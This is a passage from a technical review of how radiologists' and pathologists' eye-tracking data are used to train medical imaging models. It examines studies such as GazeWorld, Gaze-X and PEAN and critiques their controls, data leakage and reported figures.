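Beckmann and Risse also trained one model on the image alone and another on the gaze alone. Their accuracies, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

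| Input | EGD-CXR, three classes | Pneumothorax set | REFLACX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 60.0% | 79.2% | 50.6% |
| Image only | 81.5% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
| Image and gaze, one-way | 84.1% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Image and gaze, two-way | 82.8% | 86.4% | 68.1% |

The main difficulty with this approach is that gaze recordings carry traces of the radiologist's conclusion, because radiologists look differently at a chest X-ray once they have found something. In the gaze-only row, a model that never saw an X-ray scored 60% on EGD-CXR, where guessing would score about 33% because the three classes are about equal in size. A model that receives gaze at test time is therefore partly copying the reader's answer, so its extra accuracy is not evidence that it reads images better. Such a model could still be useful as a second opinion, but the fair comparison would then be with the radiologist's own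 accuracy.

On the pneumothorax set, the gaze-only model predicted "no pneumothorax" every time, and adding gaze to the image did not help. The problem is probably the model, because Saab and colleagues, who made these recordings, separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.80 using four simple statistics.

The 2.6-percentage-point gain on EGD-CXR is small. The paper's single-run accuracies for this dataset are all whole multiples of 1/107, which implies a test set of 107 images, so the gain is about three images. When Beckmann and Risse pretrained on everyday photographs instead of chest X-rays, the image-only model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.5%, and adding gaze raised it to 72.9%. Gaze therefore helped more when the model was weaker, but much less than better pretraining did.

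Their most useful result may be a correction to the accuracy reported for GazeGNN, a 2024 model that also takes gaze as an input and had held the record on EGD-CXR with 83.2%. GazeGNN's developers stopped training when the model did best on the test set, which lets the test answers influence the model. Beckmann and Risse got 82.9% when they reproduced this result, but only 71.0% when they chose the stopping point using separate validation images. This drop of about 12 points is larger than any gain from gaze in the table above.

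### Gaze as a rough outline

Segmentation models mark the pixels a lesion covers, and training one normally requires full outlines of lesions. Developers can instead use thresholded gaze maps, which take less work to produce.

In *From Gaze to Insight*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) refine this by making two masks per image. The sparse mask covers only where gaze is strongest, and the broader one covers more of the lesion but includes mistakes. They train a "teacher" network on the sparse mask, leaving uncertain pixels out of the loss, and give it a language model's description of the lesion's shape and position. A "student" network then learns from the broader mask while staying close to the teacher wherever both are confident.

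The scores below are for polyps in endoscopy images. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Annotation used in training | Annotation time | Dice across methods |
|---|---|---|
| Full outlines | 18.7 hours | 82.1–85.4% |
| Boxes | 3.1 hours | 65.7–73.3% |
| Points | 4.8 hours | 73.1–75.6% |
| Scribbles | 2.6 hours | 67.2–77.3% |
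| Gaze, other methods | 2.2 hours | 70.4–77.8% |
| Gaze, teacher and student | 2.2 hours | 80.8% |

Gaze performs well for the time it takes to collect. But the other gaze methods score in much the same range as scribbles, which took only 24 minutes longer, so the lead of the last row comes from the training procedure. The language model is not the main reason for that lead, since the system still scored 79.8% when the team left the prompt blank. It scored 75.5% when they removed the two losses that tie the student to the teacher. Chen and colleagues report their procedure only with gaze, and it might also raise the scores for boxes and scribbles. They also tested it on skin lesions, where it reached 84.2%, but the gaze for those images was simulated, so that result is not evidence about where clinicians look.

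### Matching image regions to report text

Many medical models learn from pairs of images and reports. The usual method is contrastive. The model turns each image and each report into a list of numbers, and training makes matching pairs more similar than mismatched ones. For image i in a batch, the loss is

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and report j, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close competitors. With two reports, similarities of 0.6 for the right one and 0.4 for the wrong one, and τ at 0.07, the loss is about 0.06. If both similarities are equal, it is 0.69.

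This teaches the model that a report belongs to an image, but not which part of the image a sentence describes. According to Beckmann and Risse, EGMA (Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment, 2024) matches whole images with whole reports and also aligns each sentence with the image regions the radiologist looked at while dictating it. If the radiologist dictates "small left effusion" while looking at the base of the left lung, EGMA pairs the sentence with those patches. It uses gaze only for pretraining, so the finished model can work with images that have no gaze data. Because the method depends on the link between speech and gaze, the timing errors described in the previous section can affect it.

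Another pretraining method described in the same review uses gaze without text. It trains the model to represent two patients' images similarly if radiologists looked over them in similar ways.

### Separating gaze from other explanations

By early 2023, studies already disagreed on whether gaze helps models detect abnormalities. In *Shedding light on ai in radiology*, Neves, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 studies that combined eye tracking with deep learning, and attributed the contradictory results to differences in gaze processing, model architecture and task. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 41 studies for *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, but could not calculate an average effect because the tasks, models, datasets and evaluation methods varied too much.

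The three causes Neves and colleagues name are all real. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' results are a good example of the first, since maps of the whole reading failed where maps for individual findings succeeded. But Neves and colleagues assume that gaze data contains useful information that some teams failed to extract. In some of the successful studies, the improvement may have had little to do with where the expert looked. Comparing a gaze-trained model with an image-only model can't show whether it did, because the two differ in several ways.

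The most obvious rival explanation is that gaze maps help only by showing the model where findings usually occur. The maps are bright in the middle, and most of what matters in a chest X-ray is there too. Researchers can test this by replacing every gaze map with the same average map, or with a fixed map of where each finding usually occurs. The test matters because in Lee, Go and colleagues' comparison in the previous section, which involved no image model, a map of usual locations pointed to the finding better than the whole scanpath did.

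A penalty might also help merely by restraining the model, since almost any term that discourages a network from spreading its attention over the whole image could reduce memorisation when training data are scarce. Shuffling the gaze maps tests for this and for centre bias together. Researchers give each image another image's gaze map, which preserves the maps' typical shape, spread and position but breaks their connection to the image. If the shuffled maps help as much as the real ones, the benefit did not come from the expert's reading of each image.

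Swapping gaze maps between any two images removes information about the diagnosis as well as the individual reading, since readers linger on abnormal images. Swapping only among patients with the same finding, as Lee, Go and colleagues did, keeps the diagnostic information and isolates the effect of the individual reading. λ also needs separate tuning for the shuffled maps, because a weight chosen to suit real gaze may be far too strong for useless maps, which would exaggerate the benefit of real gaze.

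Nearly any additional annotation might help a model, so gaze has to be compared with boxes or outlines that take the same effort to produce. In a knee study, Wang and colleagues found that recording gaze took 31% to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the severity of the disease, and that the two gave similar accuracy. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found gaze much less useful on chest X-rays. Their network located findings about as well with hand-drawn ellipses on 15% of the images as with gaze for all of them, so an image with gaze was worth about a seventh of an image with ellipses. They did not compare the effort each required. If the time savings from the knee study applied to chest X-rays, recording gaze would take 40% to 69% as long as drawing boxes and provide 15% of the benefit. On those figures, gaze makes sense only as a by-product of readings that radiologists would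 do anyway. The calculation is rough because the two studies differ in body part, task and method.

Luck is the easiest explanation to rule out. Networks start from random weights, so two runs of the same code can differ by a point or more. Saab and colleagues used ten runs, Beckmann and Risse used five, as did the Utah group, and Chen and colleagues used three. But repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from a small test set. An accuracy of 84% on 107 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points no matter how many times researchers retrain the network, although comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise.

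None of these controls tests whether the gaze has to come from an expert. To test that, researchers need to record novices viewing the same images. *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies* (2024) comes close to such a test. It reports that models trained on dividing-cell labels made from the gaze of 14 people with no medical background performed nearly as well as models trained on the true labels. Dividing cells are small, distinctive targets that a layperson can learn to spot, so this result may not carry over to something like early pneumonia. Together with the brain scans that Saab's team read, it suggests that part of what gaze supplies is a person's attention to a visible target.

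### A shuffled-gaze test outside medicine

The medical training experiments above mainly compare real gaze with no gaze, other ways of using gaze, or hand-drawn annotation. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) directly tested shuffled gaze in model training. They collected 7,109 recordings of people answering questions about charts, counting objects and searching for things in pictures. None of the tasks used medical images or required professional expertise.

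The team used the recordings to train a vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images. A larger model wrote step-by-step reasoning for each question, with every step tied to a point in the image, and the smaller model learned to reproduce that reasoning. In one condition, the larger model had to write a step for every human fixation. The shuffled condition had the same requirement but used fixations from a different example. A third condition used no gaze. In a fourth, the larger model could treat the fixations as suggestions, skipping some and adding points of its own.

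| Training condition | Accuracy | Agreement with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Gaze as suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The agreement score measures how much better the model's points predict where people looked than a uniform guess would. Shuffling reduced it almost to zero and left accuracy unchanged. The original model scored 55.5% before any of this training, and using every fixation had produced almost no gain for the shuffle to remove, so the experiment can't show that gaze doesn't matter for accuracy. The condition that beat the no-gaze model, by 1.1 points, has no shuffled version to compare it with.

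That small lead disappeared after further training by reinforcement learning, in which the models answered new questions and were rewarded mainly for correct answers. Both models then scored 68.8%. The gaze-trained model still placed its points more accurately, with 84.1% on or near the object it was describing, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found something similar in chest X-rays, where gaze improved how accurately findings were located but did not change how well they were detected.

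## Learning the order in which radiologists look

Most of the models described so far learn from a gaze map, which loses the order of the fixations. Suppose one radiologist looks at the base of the left lung for two seconds and then at the base of the right lung for one. Another looks at the left base for one second, the right base for one second, and the left base again for one more. Both readings produce the same map, but only the second radiologist goes back to compare the two sides. Carmody and colleagues' 1981 recordings suggest that such returns matter, because radiologists made them more often when they were less sure of a nodule.

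A model can take the fixations in order as input, as Beckmann and Risse's transformer does. They never ran it without the order, so its gains may come entirely from where the radiologists looked and for how long. Other developers train models to predict the order from the image, or use the order to set the training task.

### Predicting scanpaths

A scanpath predictor takes an image, often with the name of a finding, and produces a sequence of fixations like a radiologist's. Awasthi, Le and colleagues introduced MedGaze, a scanpath predictor for chest X-rays, in *Multimodal Learning and Cognitive Processes in Radiology* (2024). Their 2025 journal paper proposes using this "digital gaze twin" to train radiologists. Pham and colleagues built ChestSearch to go with their GazeSearch dataset. It predicts each fixation from the earlier ones, giving a map of likely positions, a duration, and a probability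 that the search ends there.

Researchers score these models by how closely their paths match recorded ones. For string-edit distance, they divide the image into lettered regions, write each path as a string of letters, and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Turning ABCD into ACD takes one deletion, so the distance is 1. ScanMatch aligns the two strings and gives more similar paths a higher score. MultiMatch compares shape, direction, length, position and duration separately. A path that resembles a radiologist's scores well on all three, whether or not it would lead to the right diagnosis.

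Lvov and Pershin (*From Human Attention to Diagnosis*, 2025) report that their predictor, LogitGaze-Med, improved such scores by 20–30% over competing models. It combines an image network trained on chest X-rays, the names of the diagnoses, and signals from a medical vision-language model about what each part of the image shows. Adding its predicted fixations to a classifier's training data improved classification by more than 5%. These fixations contain no new observations by a radiologist, so the improvement must come from what the predictor had already learned from gaze or from the vision-language model. If the predictor received the correct diagnosis as a label, its fixations could also have revealed that diagnosis to the classifier.

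### GazeWorld: predicting what the radiologist will see next

*A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses scanpaths to train an image model that needs no gaze data after training. The system, GazeWorld, starts from MedCLIP, a network already trained on chest X-rays and reports.

At the resolution used for this training, the network divides an X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. Software then assigns every fixation to the nearest patch and lists the patches in the order the radiologist first visited them, merging any later visit to a patch into the first. The path "left base, right base, left base" becomes "left base, right base", so the list no longer records the comparison in the opening example.

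For each visited patch, GazeWorld combines the description with the patch's position, its place in the sequence and how long the radiologist looked at it. A second network, the predictor, receives the first few patches and predicts the description of the next one. Its input doesn't indicate which patch comes next, so it has to predict both where the radiologist will look and what is there. The target descriptions come from a copy of the image network that moves at most 0.2% of the way towards the current network at each step. This keeps the targets steady while the network learns.

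Radiologists leave some patches unvisited, and these may still contain useful information. A third, smaller network therefore predicts the description of each unvisited patch from its position and the whole sequence of visited ones. The training loss adds the two kinds of error:

L = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ d(ẑᵢ, zᵢ) + λ · (1 / m) · Σₚ d(r̂ₚ, zₚ)

Here n is the number of visited patches and m the number of unvisited ones. The first sum runs over the visited patches from the second onwards, and compares each predicted description ẑᵢ with the correct one, zᵢ. The second sum does the same for the unvisited patches. The distance d is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the effect of outliers. Li and colleagues set λ to 1.

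To test whether the order matters, they repeated the training with the patches in random order and row by row. They then ran zero-shot tests, in which the model diagnoses images without training on labelled examples of the task. The table shows AUC on three public collections.

| Order used in training | CheXpert | RSNA pneumonia | SIIM-ACR pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze training (MedCLIP) | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.562 |
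| Row by row | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| Random | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.551 |
| Radiologists' order | 0.581 | 0.628 | 0.643 |

Training on the radiologists' order gave the best results on all three collections. But training on either substitute order made the model worse than it was at the start, so the gap between real and random order overstates the benefit of gaze. On SIIM-ACR, the gap is 0.092 and the gain over the starting model is 0.081. On CheXpert, the gap is 0.059 and the gain is only 0.015.

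These AUCs are also odd. In the same tests, Li and colleagues report 0.155 on CheXpert for CLIP, a general image-and-text model. A true AUC that low would mean that CLIP ranked the cases largely backwards, and reversing its scores would give 0.845, far better than GazeWorld, so the column may measure something other than AUC. Accuracy is easier to interpret and supports the radiologists' order more clearly. Random-order training left accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the starting model on every collection, while training in the radiologists' order raised it by 2.0 points on CheXpert, 8.0 on RSNA and 9.7 on SIIM-ACR. Li and colleagues give one figure per condition, with no spread across runs.

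This is the best evidence so far that order helps a medical model, but the control is crude. A person's next fixation is easier to predict than a random patch, if only because people often look next at something nearby. With random order, the predictor has little information about the next patch, and training may push it towards predicting an average of all the patches. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, since row-by-row order is easy to predict and did no better. But neither substitute resembles a human search, and Li and colleagues did not try another patient's scanpath or the correct scanpath reversed. They describe these runs as replacing the expert scanpaths, which leaves it unclear whether the substitutes covered the same patches. If they did not, the control also removed the radiologists' choice of locations.

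The gain also depends on the initial model. When Li and colleagues started from EGMA, which had already been trained with gaze data to match sentences to image regions, GazeWorld's training added at most 0.011 to the AUC.

GazeWorld's cleanest comparison, according to the paper, is with EGMA, because both methods start from MedCLIP and use the same recordings. With the image networks frozen and a simple classifier trained on 1% of CheXpert's labels, GazeWorld reached an AUC of 0.784 and EGMA 0.712. MedCLIP itself scored 0.747, so about half of GazeWorld's lead over EGMA comes from EGMA falling below its starting point. In these tests, GazeWorld's predictor processes the patches row by row, since there is no gaze to follow. Any benefit from the radiologists' order is therefore in the trained weights, and the finished model does not search the image as a radiologist would.

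Li and colleagues also tested whether GazeWorld's descriptions of patches help to predict scanpaths. They froze the image network and trained a small decoder on GazeSearch. Compared with LogitGaze-Med, this raised ScanMatch from 0.419 to 0.489 and lowered the edit distance from 4.68 to 3.63. GazeSearch paths have at most seven fixations, so an edit distance of 3.63 still means that about half of a typical path is wrong.

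The GazeSearch test images probably weren't new to GazeWorld. Li and colleagues pretrained the model on MIMIC-Eye, which draws on the same recordings as GazeSearch, and they do not report removing the test images first. They put 90% of their recordings in the training set, so if their split was independent of GazeSearch's, pretraining would have included most of the test images from those recordings, along with a radiologist's real scanpath. LogitGaze-Med may have had the same advantage, since Li and colleagues list the same eye-tracking collection among its training data. Beckmann and Risse removed overlapping images before pretraining their model. The diagnostic tests do not have this problem because their images come from other collections.

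It is also unclear which recordings GazeWorld was trained on. Li and colleagues describe 3,032 X-rays with gaze recorded at 60 Hz, but 3,032 is the number of recordings in REFLACX, not the number of X-rays, and REFLACX used a 1,000 Hz tracker.

### Gaze-X: turning a reading into a video

Gaze-X learns from gaze and dictation together. Lee, Jing and colleagues built the two-billion-parameter model on Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. They trained it on 2,442 REFLACX recordings and tested it on 590.

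They keep the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentions each abnormality. They take this figure from the peak in gaze that the REFLACX team measured, but a peak is a poor boundary because useful fixations lie on both sides of it. The exact choice may not matter much, though. When Lee, Go and colleagues varied the window for their combined-cue maps from 1.5 to 3 seconds, peak accuracy stayed between 78.9% and 79.8%.

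Lee, Jing and colleagues then smooth the fixations into a map. A clustering algorithm separates the areas where fixations are concentrated and discards scattered points, and each cluster gets a centre and a box. They lay the clusters over the X-ray one at a time, in the order the radiologist looked, to make an "attention video". A finding with K clusters produces K + 1 frames, one for each cluster and one showing them all together. If a radiologist looks at the left base and then the right before saying "bilateral effusions", the video has three frames. The videos for all the findings together form a summary video of the reading. The collection has more than 30,000 frames, or about ten per recording.

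This leaves out much of the search. If a radiologist silently checks the top of a lung and moves on, those fixations usually fall outside every window. The summary video presents findings in the order the radiologist mentioned them, which may differ from the order in which the radiologist noticed them. Lee, Jing and colleagues argue that Gaze-X encourages systematic coverage of the chest, but their training videos contain little of the silent checking that such coverage requires.

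The model trains on three tasks. In fine-grained visual perception, it takes a finding as input and predicts the centres and boxes of the matching clusters. Gaze trajectory mimicking pairs each finding's video with its description and each summary video with the full report. In sequential dependency awareness, the model puts the shuffled frames of a video back in order.

Lee, Jing and colleagues tested Gaze-X on three kinds of work:

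- **Writing reports.** They used CheXbert, software that sorts the findings in a report into 14 categories, to compare the model's reports with the originals. Gaze-X scored an F1 of 0.460 on MIMIC-CXR, where 1 would mean full agreement on which findings are present. Its wording overlapped with the originals more than that of the other models they compared.
- **Answering questions.** It answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly. It did much better at saying whether an abnormality was present (90.2%) than at naming the abnormality (59.4%). The scoring is lenient, since an answer counts as correct if any phrase in it matches any phrase in the reference. Some of the rival models had no training on this question set.
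- **Locating findings.** Given a phrase from a report, it outlined the right region better than general and contrastively trained models, by an average of 42% on overlap. It roughly matched models trained specifically on hand-drawn boxes.

### How far the readers agree

In their preprint, Lee, Jing and colleagues describe radiologists' search patterns as consistent, based on five radiologists who read the same 41 films. The strength of that agreement depends on how they measure it. The raw gaze paths of different readers had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. A correlation of 0.55 means one reader's position accounts for about 30% of the variation in another's. When the researchers replaced the paths with smooth maps built from the clusters, the average similarity rose above 0.90. Gaze-X's maps had an average similarity of 0.872 to the radiologists' maps.

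Smoothing alone can produce much of that increase. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape and 0 for maps with no overlap. For two round bumps with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the similarity is exp(−d² / 4σ²). If two readers look at points 2 cm apart, their similarity is 0.37 when σ is 1 cm and 0.89 when σ is 3 cm. The maps also omit the order of the clusters, so a high score is not evidence that the readers searched in the same sequence. Lee, Jing and colleagues do not report the similarity between readings of different patients, which would be a useful baseline.

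### Missed findings

Lee, Jing and colleagues also compared the findings that Gaze-X and the radiologists missed, using a majority vote of the radiologists' own reports as the reference standard. Gaze-X missed 27% of findings and correctly identified 100. The average radiologist missed 20% and correctly identified 105. These figures imply a total of about 137 findings for Gaze-X but about 131 for the radiologists, possibly because some readers had missing recordings.

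The vote favours the radiologists because they helped set the standard and the model did not. Suppose five readers each miss 24% of findings, independently of one another, and a finding counts when at least three report it. Each reader will appear to have missed only 20% of the findings that count, because a finding that one reader missed is less likely to win the vote. A model that also missed 24% would still appear to have missed 24%. On these simplified assumptions, the vote would account for more than half of the seven-point gap. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult findings, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

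A majority vote also treats a correct minority as wrong. Lee, Jing and colleagues present as a strength a case in which Gaze-X found an opacity behind the heart that only one radiologist reported. Their scoring would count that finding as a false alarm.

### What the Gaze-X experiments isolate

In the comparison that comes closest to testing order, Lee, Jing and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on boxes from the same gaze clusters as Gaze-X, but without the videos or the reordering task. They then gave both models the correct findings and asked where a radiologist would look. Gaze-X's answers correlated with the real cluster centres at 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for Qwen2-VL. Both models had learned from gaze locations, so the difference must come from the video and reordering tasks or from the additional training they involved.

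Lee, Jing and colleagues also removed each of the three tasks in turn. Performance fell every time, and fell most when they removed the video task or the reordering task. This suggests that each task is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the radiologists' viewing order, because removing a task also removes the training it provided. Putting shuffled frames back in order might help a model by making it learn how parts of the image and report fit together, as a jigsaw puzzle would.

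None of these experiments used a shuffled-gaze control. Gaze-X's third task uses shuffled frames, but it trains the model to predict their correct order. A control would train the same model on videos with shuffled frames, or with gaze from another patient with the same finding, as if they were correct.

A few test images may also have appeared in training. According to the journal version, the test set includes a random sample from the first phase of REFLACX, in which up to five radiologists read each of 59 images. The data were split by recording, so one radiologist's reading of an image could be in the training set and another's in the test set.

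### Reasoning, habit or anatomy

The order in which radiologists look could reflect diagnostic reasoning. A radiologist who notices an enlarged heart might look next at the lung bases, because heart failure often causes fluid to collect there. But a radiologist working through a checklist would also go from the heart to the diaphragm, and others might do so just because the two are next to each other. A model that predicts this eye movement correctly could have learned any of these three patterns.

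Researchers have not settled on how radiologists search. In *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025), Pham, Nguyen and colleagues labelled existing eye-tracking recordings in three ways, assuming that radiologists search systematically for one finding after another, that they explore in response to uncertainty, or that they combine the two. Their model beat the alternatives on all three sets of labels, so this does not show which assumption is right.

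Where radiologists look for a finding seems to depend on anatomy, while the order in which they look depends at least partly on the format of the image. Glöckler and Ropinski compared REFLACX with *CT-ScanGaze* (2025), a set of gaze recordings from CT scans. For the findings they analysed, the distribution of gaze from the top of the chest to the bottom was similar in both datasets, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96. But radiologists read a CT scan by scrolling through slices, so their gaze path is bound to differ from the path across a chest X-ray. The CT data are limited to 6 to 23 cases per finding.

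Fixation timing carries information about individual findings. When Lee, Go and colleagues shuffled the timing, duration and speed of the fixations within each reading, their learned selector's peak accuracy fell from 82.5% to 68.3%. But the timing was relative to the radiologist's speech, so it mostly helps to show which finding the radiologist was about to mention and offers little insight into why one fixation followed another.

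On this evidence, viewing order mainly reflects reading habits and anatomy. GazeWorld's results suggest that a human order is more useful for training than an arbitrary one, but no experiment has linked that benefit to reasoning about the individual patient. Both systems also remove behaviour in which reasoning would be easiest to see. GazeWorld merges the return visits that radiologists make when they are in doubt, and Gaze-X drops most of what they look at but do not comment on. A stronger test would keep the return visits and swap scanpaths between patients with the same finding. A model that did just as well with the swapped scanpaths would have learned a routine.

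The recordings come from very few people, which makes it harder to rule out that the learned order reflects individual habits. Gaze-X learned from five radiologists, and MIMIC-Eye adds only one more. All of them read single frontal X-rays, so neither model could learn when a radiologist would turn to a side view or an earlier film. The main REFLACX files also do not identify the readers, so developers cannot use them to test whether the learned order is common among radiologists or specific to a few.

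## Learning from pathologists' eye movements and slide navigation

A radiologist has the whole chest X-ray on screen from the start, but a pathologist has to choose which parts of a slide to magnify. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe PathoGaze1.0, a public collection of recordings, in *Eye-Tracking, Mouse Tracking, Stimulus Tracking, and Decision-Making Datasets in Digital Pathology*. One slide in the collection measures about 98,000 by 86,000 pixels. At full resolution it would fill about 2,300 of the screens the pathologists used, or more than 450 even if four fifths of it were blank glass. The pathologists spent an average of 59 seconds on each slide, so they can have seen only a small part of the tissue at high magnification.

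Panning and zooming are therefore evidence of how a pathologist judged a region. Zooming in probably means the region looked suspicious, and passing over it at low magnification probably means it looked harmless. But pathologists also zoom in to rule things out, so the signal is ambiguous, like dwell time on an X-ray. Thai and colleagues cite an earlier study of breast slides in which more panning, but not more zooming, was associated with greater diagnostic accuracy.

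### Navigation errors

Kundel's classification divides missed findings in radiology into search, recognition and decision errors. For pathology slides, Thai and colleagues add a fourth type, the navigation error, in which the reader never brings the tumour into view.

The definition depends on what counts as "in view", because all of the tissue is on screen when the slide first opens. The largest tumour region on the slide described above is 0.08 mm across. With the whole slide on screen, it covers about six pixels, or between one and two millimetres of the monitor. A useful definition must include a minimum magnification, which has to be higher for a small tumour than for a large one.

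If someone has already outlined the tumour, software can detect a navigation error from a viewport log by checking whether the visible rectangle ever overlapped the outline at sufficient magnification. Detecting a search error also requires an eye tracker. Both checks should apply to the slide as a whole, not to every patch of tumour, because, as Thai and colleagues point out, a pathologist can reach the right diagnosis without examining all of the tumour.

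### PathoGaze1.0 and the 70% figure

The PathoGaze1.0 recordings come from two experiments at Ohio State University. In the first, ten pathologists read the same 60 slides and marked the region that led to their diagnosis. In the second, nine pathologists each read a different selection of 60 slides without marking a region. Eight people took part in both experiments, so there were 11 pathologists in total, not the 19 reported in the abstract. The recordings cover 1,140 readings of 397 slides and total 18.69 hours, with 171,909 fixations. The slides come from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients in the Netherlands, and the task was to decide whether the cancer had spread to the node.

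The abstract also gives pathologists' diagnostic accuracy as around 70%, without citing a source. The first experiment's results by tumour size add up to almost the same figure, with 417 correct readings out of 600, or 69.5%.

| Largest tumour on the slide | Slides in first experiment | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 2 mm or more | 17 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
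| 0.2 to 2 mm | 25 | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| Under 0.2 mm | 3 | 10.0% | 7.1% |

The 70% accuracy depends largely on which slides the team chose. Three quarters of the slides in the first experiment contained tumour, and most of those tumours were small. In the second experiment, 60% of the slides were benign, and mostly the same readers reached an overall accuracy of about 84%. The 70% is therefore not a general estimate of how often pathologists are right. They missed more than half of the tumours between 0.2 and 2 mm and nearly all of the smaller ones, which is more informative than the overall figure. They were also fairly inconsistent. When the same person read the same slide in both experiments, the two diagnoses matched in 57 of 70 cases.

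The gaze positions are less precise than in the chest X-ray collections. Participants sat without a chin rest, and the average calibration error was 1.07° in the first experiment and 1.88° in the second. In the worst session it was 5.85°, or 382 screen pixels. When the slide described above is viewed whole, 382 pixels span about 5.5 mm of tissue, so a fixation from that session can be recorded on the wrong side of a large tumour. Thai and colleagues advise that fixation counts and durations from such sessions are still usable, but locations are less reliable.

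### PEAN: a value for every patch

The most developed attempt to train a slide model on gaze is PEAN, the Pathology Expertise Acquisition Network. It appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, after a preprint called *Decoding Expertise from Pathologists' Diagnostic Processes on Whole Slide Images*. Its developers collected 5,881 skin slides from two Chinese hospitals. The slides show moles, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Five pathologists who specialise in skin read 1,565 of the slides in front of an eye tracker, without seeing the recorded diagnoses.

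PEAN divides each slide into patches of 224 × 224 pixels at 10× magnification, the level at which the pathologists looked most often. An image encoder, a network trained beforehand and then left unchanged, converts each patch into a list of numbers. Meanwhile, software discards gaze points that fell off the tissue or came from very fast eye movements, and clusters the rest into zones. The zones, in the order in which the pathologist visited them, form a sequence, and the zone at step t receives a score:

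c(t) = (λ₁ · E_time + λ₂ · E_density) · β^(T − t)

E_time rises with the number of gaze points in the zone, and E_density rises as the zone gets closer to the other zones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. E_time is β₁^(n̄/n), where n is the number of gaze points in the zone, n̄ is the average for the slide and β₁ is at most 1. If β₁ were 0.5, a zone with the average number of points would score 0.5, and one with twice as many would score 0.71.

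The final factor gives more weight to zones visited late in the sequence, because T is the last step and β is at most 1. If β were 0.9, a zone visited four steps before the end would keep 66% of its score. This weighting suits a search that ends when the pathologist finds the deciding evidence, but is less suited to a reading in which the pathologist spots the tumour immediately and then checks the remaining tissue.

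A second network learns to predict these scores from the patches, each supplied at two magnifications along with the surrounding screen view. It also trains on random sequences of patches, which are always assigned a score of zero. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what experts value from their choices, assuming those choices are almost optimal. The random sequences are imperfect counterexamples because some will include tumour by chance, and the network then learns to score that tumour as zero.

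After training, the network assigns an "expertise value" to every patch of a new slide without an eye tracker. PEAN then uses these values in two ways.

To classify a slide, PEAN estimates the probability that each patch shows each of the five conditions, and adds this probability to the patch's expertise value. A patch with an expertise value of 0.7 and a melanoma probability of 0.2 scores 0.9 for melanoma, so it ranks above one with a value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.7, which scores 0.8. PEAN keeps the highest-ranking patches for each condition, combines them and predicts a single diagnosis. This stage is trained on whole-slide diagnoses, so nobody has to label the patches.

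A separate agent uses reinforcement learning to imitate a search. It moves across the slide, and its reward at each place is that place's expertise value. It can move one fixed step in any of eight directions but cannot zoom, so it leaves out the decisions about magnification that distinguish reading a slide from reading an X-ray. The regions it selects may still be useful, since when the team trained three existing slide classifiers on them, accuracy and AUC rose in both hospitals' test sets (p = 0.005 and p = 0.016).

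### What PEAN's gaze data cost and gained

The pathologists took an average of 36.5 seconds to read a slide and 14.2 minutes to outline its lesions by hand, so the preprint reports that gaze annotation takes about 4% as long as outlining. But it also reports 3,978 recordings, or about 2.5 per slide. If 36.5 seconds is the time for one reading, gaze annotation took about 93 seconds per slide, or 11% of the outlining time. Neither figure seems to include the time the team spent recalibrating the tracker before every slide. Gaze annotation is still much faster than outlining on any of these assumptions.

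On slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, accuracy rose from 93.1% in the preprint to 96.3% in the published paper, and AUC rose from 0.984 to 0.992. Most of the increase comes from a better image encoder. The preprint used ResNet50, which was trained on everyday photographs, while the published paper's main results use CONCH, which was trained on pathology images and text.

The published results give each method's recall for every condition, meaning the share of slides with that condition that it identified correctly, under both encoders. One can also infer from the recalls how many test slides had each condition, and so calculate the overall accuracies below. HSL is the strongest baseline trained on hand-drawn outlines, and TransMIL was trained on slide diagnoses alone.

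| Model | ResNet50, first hospital | ResNet50, second hospital | CONCH, first hospital | CONCH, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAN | 92.1% | 85.5% | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| HSL | 91.2% | 76.7% | 93.1% | 87.5% |
| TransMIL | 88.8% | 73.7% | 89.9% | 78.2% |

The baselines used the same encoder as PEAN, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. On the first hospital's slides, PEAN led HSL by 0.9 points with ResNet50 and 3.2 points with CONCH. Changing the encoder added about four points to PEAN's accuracy, more than its lead over HSL with either encoder. PEAN's ResNet50 figure is also a point lower than in the preprint, while the baselines' figures are the same.

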